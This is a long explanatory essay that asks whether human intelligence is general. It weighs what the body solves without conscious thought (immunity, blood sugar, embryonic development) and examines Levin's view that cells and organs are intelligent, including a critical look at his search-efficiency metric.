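# Is human intelligence general? The argument from the problems humans can and cannot understand

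## What does it mean to call human intelligence general?

General intelligence is the ability to handle many different kinds of problems, including unfamiliar kinds. Humans are the textbook example. A person can learn chess, law or plumbing, although evolution prepared nobody for any of them. But a person cannot make an antibody, a protein the immune system uses to recognise a particular virus or bacterium, by deciding to. Finding an antibody that fits a new germ is a hard problem, yet human bodies make antibodies all the time without deliberate thought.

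Some researchers conclude from limits like this that human intelligence is specialised, meaning that it suits a limited set of problems at the expense of others. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues write in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is "not general in any meaningful way". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) that "humans are not general intelligences". Their opponents think nothing could meet this standard. Much of the disagreement depends on what "general" means and what counts as a problem.

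### The argument

Two terms first. A problem domain is a family of related problems, such as navigation, chess or the control of blood sugar. Conscious thought is the deliberate reasoning that a person can report, as opposed to everything else the brain and body do. The argument from the body then runs:

1. A general intelligence handles problems in all domains, or nearly all.
2. Regulating immunity, setting hormone levels and building a body from an embryo are problem domains.
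3. Conscious thought does not govern these processes, and it understands them only in part.
4. So human intelligence is not general, even if it is the most general intelligence known.

The last clause is there because "most general" only compares. The tallest building in a village may have two storeys.

The strength of the argument depends a lot on how strictly one reads premise 1. On Yampolskiy's very strict reading, an agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. One counterexample is then enough to show that human intelligence is not general, and it need not involve antibodies. Software can recover passwords from the sound of typing and tell from an image of the retina whether someone smokes, and he doubts that any unaided person could learn to do either. The milder reading, "nearly all domains", is closer to how people ordinarily use the word, but it requires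 a way to count domains. One would have to decide, for example, whether hormone regulation is one domain or fifty, and whether it counts as much as language. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that nobody can sort and weight all possible goals and environments without being arbitrary. If they are right, "nearly all" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a list of domains.

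Another argument for the same conclusion does not depend on physiology. People who cite medicine, mathematics and music as proof of human breadth are drawing on a list that humans wrote. In a lecture reported by Currin (2024) in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of Goldfeder's, said that the problems people can imagine are just the problems people can imagine. This is a tautology, but a useful one, because the list would look complete to humans whether it covered most of the possible problems or almost none of them. Yampolskiy quotes a similar thought from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who observed that dogs smell odours humans cannot and suggested that there may also be thoughts human brains cannot think.

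The antibody argument relies on specific problems, so anyone can check whether they are real and how much progress people have made on them. But nobody can name a problem of the kind that the argument from the unimaginable relies on, so nobody can refute that argument or give an example to support it.

### Solving, governing and understanding

"Handles" in premise 1 could mean three different things. Solving a problem means reaching the goal. Governing a process means steering it by deliberate choice. Understanding a process means being able to explain and predict it. Blood sugar is an example of how one of these can occur without another.

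About four grams of glucose circulate in the blood of a 70-kilogram person, according to Wasserman (2009), in *Four grams of glucose*. *The Pathogenesis of Diabetes* describes how the pancreas keeps the concentration within roughly 4 to 6 millimoles per litre. When the level rises after a meal, its beta cells release the hormone insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose and makes the liver store it. When the level falls too low, its alpha cells release another hormone, glucagon, which makes the liver break down its store and produce new glucose. Levels far outside the normal range cause symptoms from headaches and tiredness to coma and death, as *Rho Family GTPases and Rho GEFs in Glucose Homeostasis* notes. A healthy baby's body solves this problem all day, though the baby neither controls the process nor understands it.

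In type 1 diabetes the beta cells stop producing insulin, and the patient has to control consciously what the pancreas used to control automatically. According to *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, patients test their blood at least four times a day, inject insulin before every meal and again for the night (or use a pump), and adjust their doses for carbohydrates, exercise and past experience. One estimate is that they make about 180 health decisions a day. Even so, their blood sugar is often too high or too low. People can therefore control blood sugar by conscious reasoning, with the help of a syringe and a meter, but not as well as a healthy pancreas does without reasoning.

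Doctors could control blood sugar with insulin long before anyone could explain how it worked. Researchers in Toronto discovered insulin in 1921, and the drug company Eli Lilly was selling it within a year, in what *Starvation in the Midst of Plenty* describes as total ignorance of its chemical identity. Working out its structure took nearly three more decades, and nobody could measure insulin in the blood until 1959. How it acts on the body remained an open question until late in the century, as Leroux, Boutchueng-Djidjou and Faure (2021) recount in *Insulin's Discovery*. Doctors in 1925 could keep children alive because they knew that insulin lowered blood sugar and roughly by how much.

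People can also understand a process without being able to control it directly. A physiologist who can describe every step between a rise in glucose and the release of insulin cannot make her own beta cells release it at will. She can trigger the release by eating, as can people who have never heard of beta cells.

The claim that humans cannot handle blood sugar is therefore false if "handle" means solve. If it means govern, the claim is false of people who inject insulin and true of healthy people, except for what they do by eating and exercising. If it means understand, the claim was mostly true in 1921 and is much less true now. Premise 3 is only about governing and understanding, and its force depends on assuming that these are the achievements that matter.

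### Three senses of "general"

In the argument above, "general" means breadth across domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say a being has general intelligence in this sense if it can use information to reach many different goals under many different conditions. Such intelligence comes in degrees, because even a very simple goal-seeking thing succeeds in some conditions and no finite being succeeds in all of them. They add that humans do badly in most places, such as the deep sea, the inside of the Earth's crust or the centre of a star, where nearly every human plan fails at once.

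Breadth can mean what an educated adult can already do or what a person could be trained to do. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that writers conflate the two, and they regard both as circular because each defines generality by human abilities and then finds that humans have it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, partly agrees in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He uses "generality" for the ability to cope with entirely new tasks within the range of human experience, and admits that this is general only in a limited sense. He reserves "universality" for an ability that would extend to any task one could practically tackle in this universe.

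A different sense comes from the theory of computation. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used this sense in December 2025 when he replied to LeCun that brains are general "in the Turing Machine sense", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. A system can be general in this sense without having breadth. A new laptop, for example, is Turing-complete apart from its finite memory, but it can't draft contracts or play chess until somebody gives it a program to do so.

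Psychologists use the word in a third sense, for the *g* factor. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He inferred a single underlying quantity, *g* for "general", on which people differ. In his data, pupils' French results correlated 0.67 with their English results and 0.88 with a score that combined all the tests, according to *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong. The positive correlations between tests are among the most replicated findings in psychology, though *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* reports a lively debate about what *g* is. It may not be a single thing. In the sampling theory, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* sets out,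 any two tests draw on some of the same basic mental processes, and that overlap is enough to make the scores correlate.

Whatever produces it, *g* measures differences between people and says nothing about how many kinds of problem the species can handle. The simplest version of the model makes this plain:

score = average for the test + (weight of the test × the person's *g*) + remainder

Correlations depend on how people's scores vary around the average, not on the average itself. If everyone became ten points better at geometry overnight, the calculation would return the same *g* for everybody. If everyone lost all grasp of geometry, the subject would drop out of the calculation, because identical scores correlate with nothing. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that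 test designers leave out questions that everybody passes or everybody fails, and they propose a separate measure for the generality of an individual. Everybody would fail a question that required making an antibody on purpose, so no intelligence test could register that inability as a limit.

Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. People's results in sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and throwing a basketball probably correlate, so a statistician could extract a "physical *g*" from them. But that correlation would not show that a very fit person can survive on the surface of Venus.

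*g* also doesn't have to be a mechanism inside each person. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, compare it to birth weight. Differences in birth weight may underlie many differences in health and athletic ability, but nobody has a birth-weight organ. The paper also cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who wrote that studying a single person could never have revealed *g*. Testing people day after day has provided some evidence on this. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* found that a healthy young adult's good day on one task did little to predict how they would do on other tasks that day, and that *g* was less prominent within people than between them.

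*General Intelligence and Evolutionary Adaptation* (2017) calls the relation between *g* and an evolved general ability controversial. It describes "realist" accounts on which the abilities behind *g* correspond to brain functions that natural selection shaped. *General intelligence* accepts *g* as weak evidence for an evolved general ability, but looks for better evidence in the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which comparisons among humans cannot measure. Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary of AI. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the phrase "artificial general intelligence" appealed early on partly because it echoed the psychologists' term.

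### Which premise each side attacks

Defenders of human generality mostly dispute premise 1. The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, grants that human intelligence is not universal and that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best machines, but denies that this matters. It notes that humans now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, in machines they designed, and it proposes judging generality by how much a mind can learn. *General intelligence* adds a more technical objection. A long random string of characters can be scrambled with a secure code so that no reasoner small enough to fit in the physical universe could work out the original, yet a trivial program with the answer stored inside it "solves" the problem at once. If a single failure disqualified a reasoner from being general, nothing could be general and the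 word would have no use.

The critics can accept that last step. Goldfeder and colleagues want to give up generality as a goal for AI, partly because they think no finite system could have it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) likewise finds that humans satisfy no formal notion of generality, since they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. On this point the two camps often agree about what people can do but disagree about whether it is fair to call it "general".

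The strongest support for premise 2 comes from the biologist Michael Levin. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he treats gene expression, anatomy and physiology as problem spaces, meaning sets of possible states that a living system navigates to reach better ones. He suggests in *Bioelectric networks* (2023) that people overlook this because their senses face outwards and they cannot taste their own blood chemistry. A sceptic can agree that the pancreas keeps glucose steady but deny that this takes intelligence, any more than digestion does. Levin's view also raises a problem for the argument, because if the liver and the immune system are intelligent problem-solvers, their intelligence is human too, and human intelligence is broader than it seemed. The argument's conclusion follows only if conscious thought alone counts as human intelligence.

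Thane Ruthenis resists both premise 3 and the step from it to the conclusion. In the LessWrong discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?*, he maintains that nobody has yet observed anything that humans are unable to model, which would mean the gaps in physiology are unfinished work. He also calls human general intelligence "privilege-constrained" because it lacks full access to the rest of the mind and cannot, for example, rewrite a person's instincts. The same reasoning extends to glands and antibodies. On this view, lacking access to them doesn't show that a mind lacks general intelligence, just as being locked out of a house doesn't show that a plumber can't mend its boiler. Goldfeder and colleagues, however, would judge a mind by what it manages under its actual limits, including limits of time, memory and attention, and by that standard a lack of access that has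 never been overcome is a limit of the mind itself.

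## What problems does the body solve without conscious thought?

The argument from the body treats immunity, hormone levels and the building of an embryo as problem domains. Each has a real goal, because a body can fail at it, sometimes fatally.

### Immunity

The immune system has to destroy viruses, bacteria and parasites without harming the body's own cells, and it has to tell them apart largely by the shapes of their molecules. New germs keep appearing, so no inherited list of them could be complete. Sender, Weiss and colleagues estimated in *The total mass, number, and distribution of immune cells* (2023) that an average adult has about 1.8 trillion immune cells, weighing about 1.2 kilograms in total.

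The cells that matter most here are B cells, which make antibodies, and T cells, which kill infected cells or help other immune cells respond. Both carry receptors, surface proteins that bind to some molecular shapes and not to others.

Until the 1980s nobody could explain how a body makes so many different receptors, because the human genome has no room for a separate gene for each. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Immune tolerance* (2025), each developing cell joins gene segments at random. One half of a typical T cell receptor combines one of 54 segments of one type with one of 61 of another. The other half combines one segment from each of three types, which have about 67, 2 and 14 segments. These choices allow about six million combinations. The cell also trims the ends of the segments and inserts random DNA letters before joining them, which raises the theoretical number of receptors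 above 10^15, or a million billion. For antibodies, *AntiRef* gives an estimate of up to 10^18.

A body can hold only a fraction of the possible T cell receptors. One T cell of each of 10^15 types would weigh about 500 kilograms, according to *How many TCR clonotypes does a body maintain?* In *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire*, Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026) conclude that the T cells that have not yet encountered a germ carry at least 100 million different receptors. The true number may be far higher, because blood samples miss most of the rare ones. A fraction can be enough because one receptor can bind several targets, and as many as 500 different receptors may bind the same target.

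When a germ arrives, the few cells whose receptors happen to fit it multiply. Before the infection, anywhere from one in ten million to one in two thousand T cells may fit a given target. Because so few cells fit at first, the response takes a few days to build up. Some of their descendants survive as memory cells, which makes the response faster the next time the same germ appears.

B cells also improve their antibodies by a process much like natural selection. It happens in germinal centres, clusters of rapidly dividing B cells that form in lymph nodes and similar organs after an infection. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard account. In one zone of the germinal centre, the antibody genes mutate, averaging about one change per 1,000 letters of DNA in each cell generation. The cells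 then move to a second zone, where they compete for help from T cells. Those that bind the germ well tend to get this help and return to the first zone to divide and mutate again.

Mutations harm an antibody far more often than they improve it. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* (DeWitt, Vora and colleagues, 2026) studied mice whose germinal centres all started from the same antibody. Of the more than 4,000 possible single changes the team tested, about 36% clearly weakened the antibody's binding or reduced the amount of it on the cell surface, and fewer than 4% clearly improved its binding. Yet typical binding had improved in 117 of the 119 germinal centres they examined 15 or 20 days after immunisation, on average about tenfold by day 20. In simulations with the same mutations but no selection, binding became about five times weaker.

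The search also missed good solutions. Some of the best changes required mutations in two neighbouring DNA letters, and fewer than 2% of the B cells had any of these changes. In another group of mice, the best cells still lacked them after ten weeks of selection.

Very successful B cells divide many times in a row without selection in between, so harmful mutations ought to pile up. Ten rounds of division turn one cell into 1,024. At the usual mutation rate, only about 18 of them would keep the original version of the larger antibody gene segment that Pae and colleagues sequenced. But the team estimated that real bursts of division produce several hundred identical cells. Their further experiments on mice showed that this happens because mutation largely pauses while the cells divide rapidly.

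Random assembly inevitably produces some receptors that bind the body's own molecules. The thymus, an organ behind the breastbone where T cells mature, removes some of the T cells that carry them. Thymus cells make small amounts of proteins otherwise found only in other organs, and young T cells die if they bind strongly to these proteins. Immunologists long thought this was the only safeguard. The Nobel Assembly calls the process robust but imperfect. Sodi and colleagues see rather little evidence that the thymus removes every T cell able to attack a given part of the body.

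Regulatory T cells restrain the self-reactive T cells that escape elimination in the thymus. In 1995 Shimon Sakaguchi and colleagues took T cells from healthy mice, removed those with a surface protein called CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients developed autoimmune disease in the thyroid, stomach, joints and other organs. When the researchers supplied the missing cells soon afterwards, the mice stayed healthy.

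Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell reached the same cells through genetics. They studied scurfy mice, a strain whose males die of autoimmune disease, and narrowed the cause to a stretch of DNA with about 20 genes. The last gene they checked had two extra DNA letters. They named it *Foxp3* and showed that working copies rescued the mice. Faults in the human version cause IPEX, a disease that kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant. In 2003 Sakaguchi's team showed that *Foxp3* is active in regulatory T cells and can turn ordinary T cells into them. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

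A person with an infection may notice a fever, tiredness or swollen lymph nodes in the neck. They cannot tell from these symptoms which receptors fit the germ, and they feel nothing when regulatory T cells prevent an immune attack on their thyroid.

### Blood sugar and stress hormones

The brain normally runs on glucose and needs a constant supply, but too much glucose in the blood damages tissues. Meals make this balance hard to keep. In *Novel deuterium metabolic imaging technique reveals distinct patterns* (Brunasso, Lange and colleagues, 2026), ten healthy adults drank 60 grams of glucose, about fifteen times the amount that normally circulates in the blood. Their blood glucose rose from an average of 5.2 millimoles per litre to a peak of only 7.5.

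The body has to manage this sum:

change in blood glucose = glucose from the gut + glucose from the liver and kidneys − glucose that tissues take up

Between meals, almost no glucose enters the blood from the gut. The liver supplies about 80% of the glucose and the kidneys supply the rest, and the brain uses roughly half of it (Dimitriadis, Maratou and colleagues, 2021, *Regulation of Postabsorptive and Postprandial Glucose Metabolism by Insulin-Dependent and Insulin-Independent Mechanisms*). After a meal, glucose from the gut rises sharply, and the body compensates by releasing less from the liver and kidneys and moving more into the tissues.

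In the volunteers, insulin rose more than eightfold, from 43 to 366 picomoles per litre, and glucagon fell by about three quarters. The glucose in the drink carried a chemical label, so Brunasso and colleagues could distinguish it from glucose made by the body. They calculated that the body's production fell by 63% over three hours. The liver stores about half of the glucose from such a drink, and muscle and the brain take up most of the rest. As the glucose level falls, insulin falls, glucagon rises and the liver resumes releasing glucose.

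The pancreas regulates blood glucose by negative feedback, in which a change sets off a response that opposes it. Like a thermostat, it needs no information about what caused the change. In an experiment that Dimitriadis and colleagues describe, healthy people drank 25, 50 or 75 grams of glucose. Their blood glucose followed a similar course each time, because the larger drinks led to more insulin and faster glucose uptake.

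Feedback alone would always respond a little late, because it starts only after blood glucose has changed. The gut helps by releasing hormones that boost insulin secretion when food arrives. Swallowed glucose therefore triggers more insulin than a drip into a vein that raises blood glucose by the same amount.

One hormone can coordinate several organs because they differ in their sensitivity to it. Insulin halves the release of fat from fat tissue at about 13 microunits per millilitre of blood and halves the production of glucose at about 29. Muscle reaches half its maximum response at about 55. After a small meal, the liver therefore makes most of the adjustment, and muscle contributes when a larger meal raises insulin further. Cells inside the pancreas also signal to each other. *Temporal Patterns of Glucagon and Its Relationships with Glucose and Insulin* describes evidence that beta cells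 release more insulin when alpha cells are next to them.

A longer feedback loop controls the stress hormone cortisol. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone called CRH. This makes the pituitary gland just below it release another hormone, ACTH, which travels in the blood to the adrenal glands above the kidneys and makes them release cortisol. Cortisol raises the supply of glucose, among many other effects. It also suppresses the release of both CRH and ACTH, so the response limits itself. The loop reacts to stress and also follows a daily rhythm, with cortisol rising before dawn. Together with growth hormone, cortisol makes muscles burn more fat, which leaves glucose for the brain during the overnight fast.

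People feel hunger and fullness, and they feel shaky when their blood sugar gets very low. They notice fear or a racing heart, and a frightening thought can set off the stress loop. But they cannot sense their cortisol level directly or tell whether their liver is storing or releasing glucose.

### Building a body

A human being starts as one cell about a tenth of a millimetre across. That cell gives rise to about 400 major cell types, according to *The human cell count and size distribution*. Nearly all of the resulting cells carry the same DNA. A nerve cell differs from a liver cell because different genes are active in it, so the embryo has to switch on the right genes in the right places.

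Chemical gradients are one way to do this, and the fruit fly provides the classic example. The mother leaves the instructions for a protein called Bicoid at the end of the egg that will become the head. The protein spreads from there, and its concentration falls with the distance *x* from that end:

concentration = C₀ × e^(−*x*/λ)

Here C₀ is the concentration at the head end, and λ is the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37% of its starting value. In an egg half a millimetre long, λ is about a tenth of a millimetre. A gene that switches on only where the concentration exceeds a threshold *T* will be active from the head end as far as *x* = λ × ln(C₀/*T*). Genes with different thresholds divide the egg into regions, much as organs with different sensitivities respond differently to the same insulin. The biologist Lewis Wolpert set out the general idea in 1969 using a French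 flag, in which cells turn blue, white or red according to the concentration around them.

In 1988, Wolfgang Driever and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard tested whether the concentration of the protein Bicoid fixes the boundaries between regions of the fruit fly embryo. They changed the number of *bicoid* genes in the mothers. With more copies, the embryo's head region extended further back. Later measurements found smaller shifts than concentration alone would predict, so Bicoid can't be the only signal that fixes the boundaries.

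Networks of genes add the detail. The genes that respond to Bicoid make proteins that switch further genes on or off. Some pairs of genes suppress each other, so wherever one is slightly more active it shuts the other down, which sharpens the blurred boundary between them. Within hours of fertilisation the fly embryo has seven stripes of gene activity, and then fourteen. Another family, the Hox genes, affects which body parts form along the length of the animal, in both flies and humans.

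In the early fly embryo, proteins can drift freely between nuclei because no membranes separate them. Human embryos have separate cells from the start, and these cells affect one another by releasing molecules that bind to other cells' receptors. For example, cells along the underside of the future spinal cord release a protein called Sonic hedgehog. The cells above become motor neurons or other types of nerve cell, depending on how much of the protein reaches them and for how long. A cell's type therefore depends on its position, although the cell responds only to the chemistry of its surroundings.

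Embryonic development can survive a drastic disturbance. In 1891 Hans Driesch shook two-cell sea urchin embryos until the cells separated. He expected half-larvae, but single cells grew into smaller, whole larvae. Human embryos sometimes split naturally, producing identical twins in roughly one birth in 250.

A split embryo can form two complete bodies because its early cells each have the full set of genes and are not yet committed to any body part. A cell's fate depends on its position in the embryo, which changes when the embryo splits. In a mammal embryo a few days old, the outer cells begin to form the placenta and the inner cells the body. If the embryo splits before that stage, each half forms its own outer and inner cells. If it splits later, two groups of inner cells can each form a head end and a tail end. After about two weeks, the body axis is in place, and a split is usually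 incomplete and produces conjoined twins.

Experiments on frogs have shown how half an embryo can restore a gradient. Activity of a signal called BMP is high on the belly side and low on the back. Cells on the back can make a similar protein, ADMP, but high BMP activity suppresses it. When researchers cut away the belly half, BMP activity drops, so the remaining cells make more ADMP, which rebuilds the high end of the gradient. This feedback works like the control of blood sugar, but it needs the right cells to start from. When Hans Spemann divided newt embryos with a loop of hair, a half without the region that organises the back grew into a lump of belly tissue.

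No one is aware of any of this. The embryo lays down its body axis before it has a brain, when the mother may not yet know she is pregnant.

### Control without a planner

Each of these problems involves many variables, and cells do most of the work by responding to signals in their immediate surroundings. No cell contains a picture of the finished body or a list of the germs the body will encounter. There is some central coordination, especially of hormones. The hypothalamus starts the cortisol response, and the nervous system adjusts insulin. But the brain does this without the person's deliberate choice, and beta cells isolated in a laboratory dish still release insulin when glucose rises.

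The domains differ most in where the solutions come from. Evolution supplied the feedback loops for blood sugar and cortisol, along with most of their settings, and these loops deal with much the same disturbances in every generation. The embryo's gene networks are also inherited, though they can cope with accidents such as the embryo splitting in two. In immunity, the genes supply a way of searching for receptors, and the ones that work against a particular germ emerge during a person's life. A newborn's pancreas can respond to the first feed, but the baby depends on its mother's antibodies for protection against many infections for some months, while its own immune system is exposed to the germs around it.

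## Is what cells and organs do a form of intelligence?

Michael Levin thinks that the processes that steady blood sugar, or build a whole body from half an embryo, are literally intelligent. He and collaborators including Chris Fields, Giovanni Pezzulo and Robert Chis-Ciure define intelligence as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means, a definition usually credited to the psychologist William James. In 1890 James wrote that iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds a way round.

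The definition doesn't mention brains, so it can apply to a cell or an organ. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, illustrate it with thirst. A person can get water from a fridge, a waiter or a river, and someone stranded on a desert island might light a fire to attract a ship. They describe human problem-solving as flexible but bounded, and think cells have the same kind of flexibility, with smaller goals and fewer ways of reaching them.

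### Problem spaces

In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Fields and Levin (2022) describe a problem space as a set of states with some notion of the distance between them. In ordinary space, the states are positions. In physiological space, a state might be a combination of glucose, insulin and glucagon levels, and releasing a hormone moves the body from one state to another. In the space of gene activity, a state is a pattern of which genes are more or less active. In anatomical space, a state is a body shape, which cells change by dividing, migrating and dying. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* defines intelligence as skill in reaching the good regions of any such space without getting stuck in a poor state.

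In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin points out that people cannot taste their own blood chemistry, and he asks readers to imagine having something like a tongue that faces into the bloodstream. He expects that anyone who had one would naturally see how clever their liver and kidneys are.

The thought experiment explains how people could overlook an intelligent liver, but doesn't show that the liver is intelligent. A person with the extra tongue would taste glucose rising and falling back, and a simple feedback loop could produce that. To find out whether the liver is more like Romeo or the filings, someone would have to block its usual route and see what it did.

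Levin puts clocks, thermostats, animals and people on one scale, according to the most efficient way to change what they do. A clock needs a repair, a thermostat needs a new setting, a dog responds to training and a person can respond to an argument. Experiments have to determine where the liver belongs. Levin does not claim that organs plan or use language, and he mostly sets consciousness aside. He also accepts that one can rate a system too highly; for example, attributing hopes to a thermostat doesn't help anyone predict or control it.

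### Obstacles that evolution did not prepare for

Newt kidneys fit James's definition closely, because newts can form the same kidney tube by different methods. A cross-section of a tube normally shows eight to ten cells around a hollow. Researchers produced newts whose cells had extra copies of the genome, which makes each cell larger. According to Pezzulo and Levin, these newts had normal bodies but fewer cells around each tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself and left a hollow in the middle. Ordinary tubes depend on cells communicating with their neighbours, whereas the one-cell tube depends on the cell bending its internal skeleton.

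In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) made the faces of frog tadpoles form abnormally on one side. They injected messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, into one cell of each two-cell embryo. As the tadpoles grew, the team tracked 32 landmarks on their heads. *Study shows developing organisms can identify and fix abnormalities* (2012), an account from their university, reports that the jaws and gill arches came to look largely normal before the tadpoles turned into frogs. Eyes and noses also improved, but did not always reach the right shape and place.

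The parts of a tadpole's face normally shift only slightly as it grows, but in the badly malformed tadpoles they moved a long way. A fixed set of inherited movements would have left the displaced parts in the wrong places, so the movements must depend somehow on where the parts are. The team proposed that facial structures exchange signals with a reference point, such as the brain, but had not identified the signals.

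Whether a face recovers also depends on what damaged it. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025), Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin used two drugs to cause defects. After thioridazine, the shape of the eyes and the angle of the mouth returned to normal, although some jaw cartilage did not fully recover. After ivermectin, the defects persisted or grew worse, and eyes that had looked normal at first became misshapen. The ivermectin tadpoles also had too few nerves in their heads, and the researchers suspect that the nervous system helps with the repair. If it does, the scrambled faces are poor evidence that intelligence can exist without nerves.

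The same caution applies to tadpoles with eyes on their tails. *Bioelectric networks* describes tadpoles that had no eyes in their heads and a single eye on the tail, with a nerve running to the spinal cord instead of the brain. They could still learn to respond to coloured light, although none of their ancestors had such wiring. *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* reports that a drug that activates certain serotonin receptors encouraged nerves to grow from the grafted eyes. Some of the treated tadpoles learned to use colour to avoid punishment, and their rate of punishments halved between the first and last training sessions. These tadpoles have brains, so much of the flexibility may come from the brain making sense of signals that arrive by an unusual route.

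Fields, Pezzulo and Chis-Ciure have each written with Levin about another animal, the flatworm. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept flatworms in water containing barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, which cells need to control the voltage across their membranes. Within three days about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. New tissue appeared at the wound after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. After 30 days in fresh water they lost this tolerance, and barium then destroyed their heads within a day, so the worms had not acquired a permanent genetic change.

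About 2,700 of the 138,026 coding sequences the team examined were more active or less active in the new heads. Fields and Levin point out that flatworms do not encounter barium in the wild, so they had no chance to evolve a specific response to it. Flatworm cells also divide too slowly to adapt as bacteria do, through random changes that let a rare survivor repopulate the colony. Nobody knows how the cells arrive at a pattern of gene activity that works. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may generalise. Barium disturbs the voltage across cell membranes, as do other stresses that flatworms have faced for a very long time, and the cells may respond to the disturbance whatever its cause.

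### Measuring how much searching an organism saves

In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed a way to quantify such achievements. They adapted the problem space, an idea Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed for human problem-solving. A researcher defines a problem space by specifying five things: the possible states, the moves between them and the resources each move takes, the moves that are physically impossible, a standard for judging states, and how far ahead the system can look. They estimate that an amoeba looks about a third of a second ahead, the time a chemical signal takes to diffuse across the cell, and a regenerating flatworm about six hours.

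They then compare the organism with a random search of the same space:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the organism's search)

K can be calculated from time, energy or any other resource that both searches use. If K is 0, the organism does no better than chance. Each increase of 1 in K means the organism is ten times more efficient, and a negative K means it does worse than chance.

A lock with three digits has 1,000 combinations. Someone who guesses at random, without keeping track of earlier guesses, needs 1,000 attempts on average. Someone who knows the first two digits and guesses the third in the same way needs 10. The ratio is 100, so K is 2.

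Chis-Ciure and Levin's estimate for an amoeba is similar. The cell has to crawl about 100 micrometres, ten times its own length, up a chemical gradient. A cell wandering at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover that distance. This time is roughly the square of the distance divided by the rate at which the cell spreads out, which experiments put at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. Real amoebae that follow the gradient take about 100 seconds, so they are 150 to 200 times faster, which gives a K of 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula halves the time for the random search and lowers K to about 1.9 to 2.0, so the choice of formula makes little difference here.

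For the flatworm, they suppose that ten of the 2,700 responsive genes have to change together. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. A headless worm has about 100,000 stem cells, each of which divides roughly every 30 hours. If every stem cell tried a new combination at each division, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 37 days, or 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which is about 10²¹ times faster than the blind search, so K is about 21.

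Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative because they restrict the blind search to genes already known to respond to barium. If the search covered all 138,026 coding sequences, K would be about 38. But K is much lower under other assumptions. *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026), a later experiment with individual worms, found only 132 genes whose activity differed between barium-adapted worms and undisturbed ones. It measured whole worms, whereas the 2019 team had measured heads, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but either could serve as the pool for a blind search. And no one has shown that ten genes have to change. The first row below is the published estimate, and the others repeat the calculation with different numbers of genes.

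| Genes to choose from | Genes that must change together | Time for the blind search | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 132 | 10 | 11 million years | 8 |
| 2,700 | 3 | 112 years | 3 |
| 132 | 3 | 5 days | −0.9 |

In the last row, the blind search beats the worm. The calculation also counts only one combination as successful. If a million combinations would work, the published K of 21 would fall to 15.

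Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used as the baseline. They see this as an advantage because anyone who calculates K has to state their assumptions. That is a good reason to use K to compare organisms on the same problem under the same assumptions. But we can't tell much about how intelligent flatworms are from the figure of 10²¹ until someone finds out how many genes have to change and how many combinations work.

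### The dispute over cognition without brains

The philosopher Fred Adams objects that researchers such as Levin stretch words like "memory" and "decision" beyond their proper meaning. For Adams, genuine cognition requires representations, which are inner states that stand for something else. A representation can be false, and it presents its object in a particular way, so someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, even though they are the same man.

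Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with another experiment on flatworms. Researchers used a drug to alter the pattern of voltages across a worm's body. The worm still had one head and normal anatomy, but when they cut it, the middle piece grew a head at each end. Worms altered this way keep producing two-headed worms when cut again. The voltage pattern therefore corresponds to the body the worm would build after an injury, which can differ from the body it has. Chis-Ciure and Levin call the pattern a representation, and they think cells can misread such patterns and build abnormal bodies.

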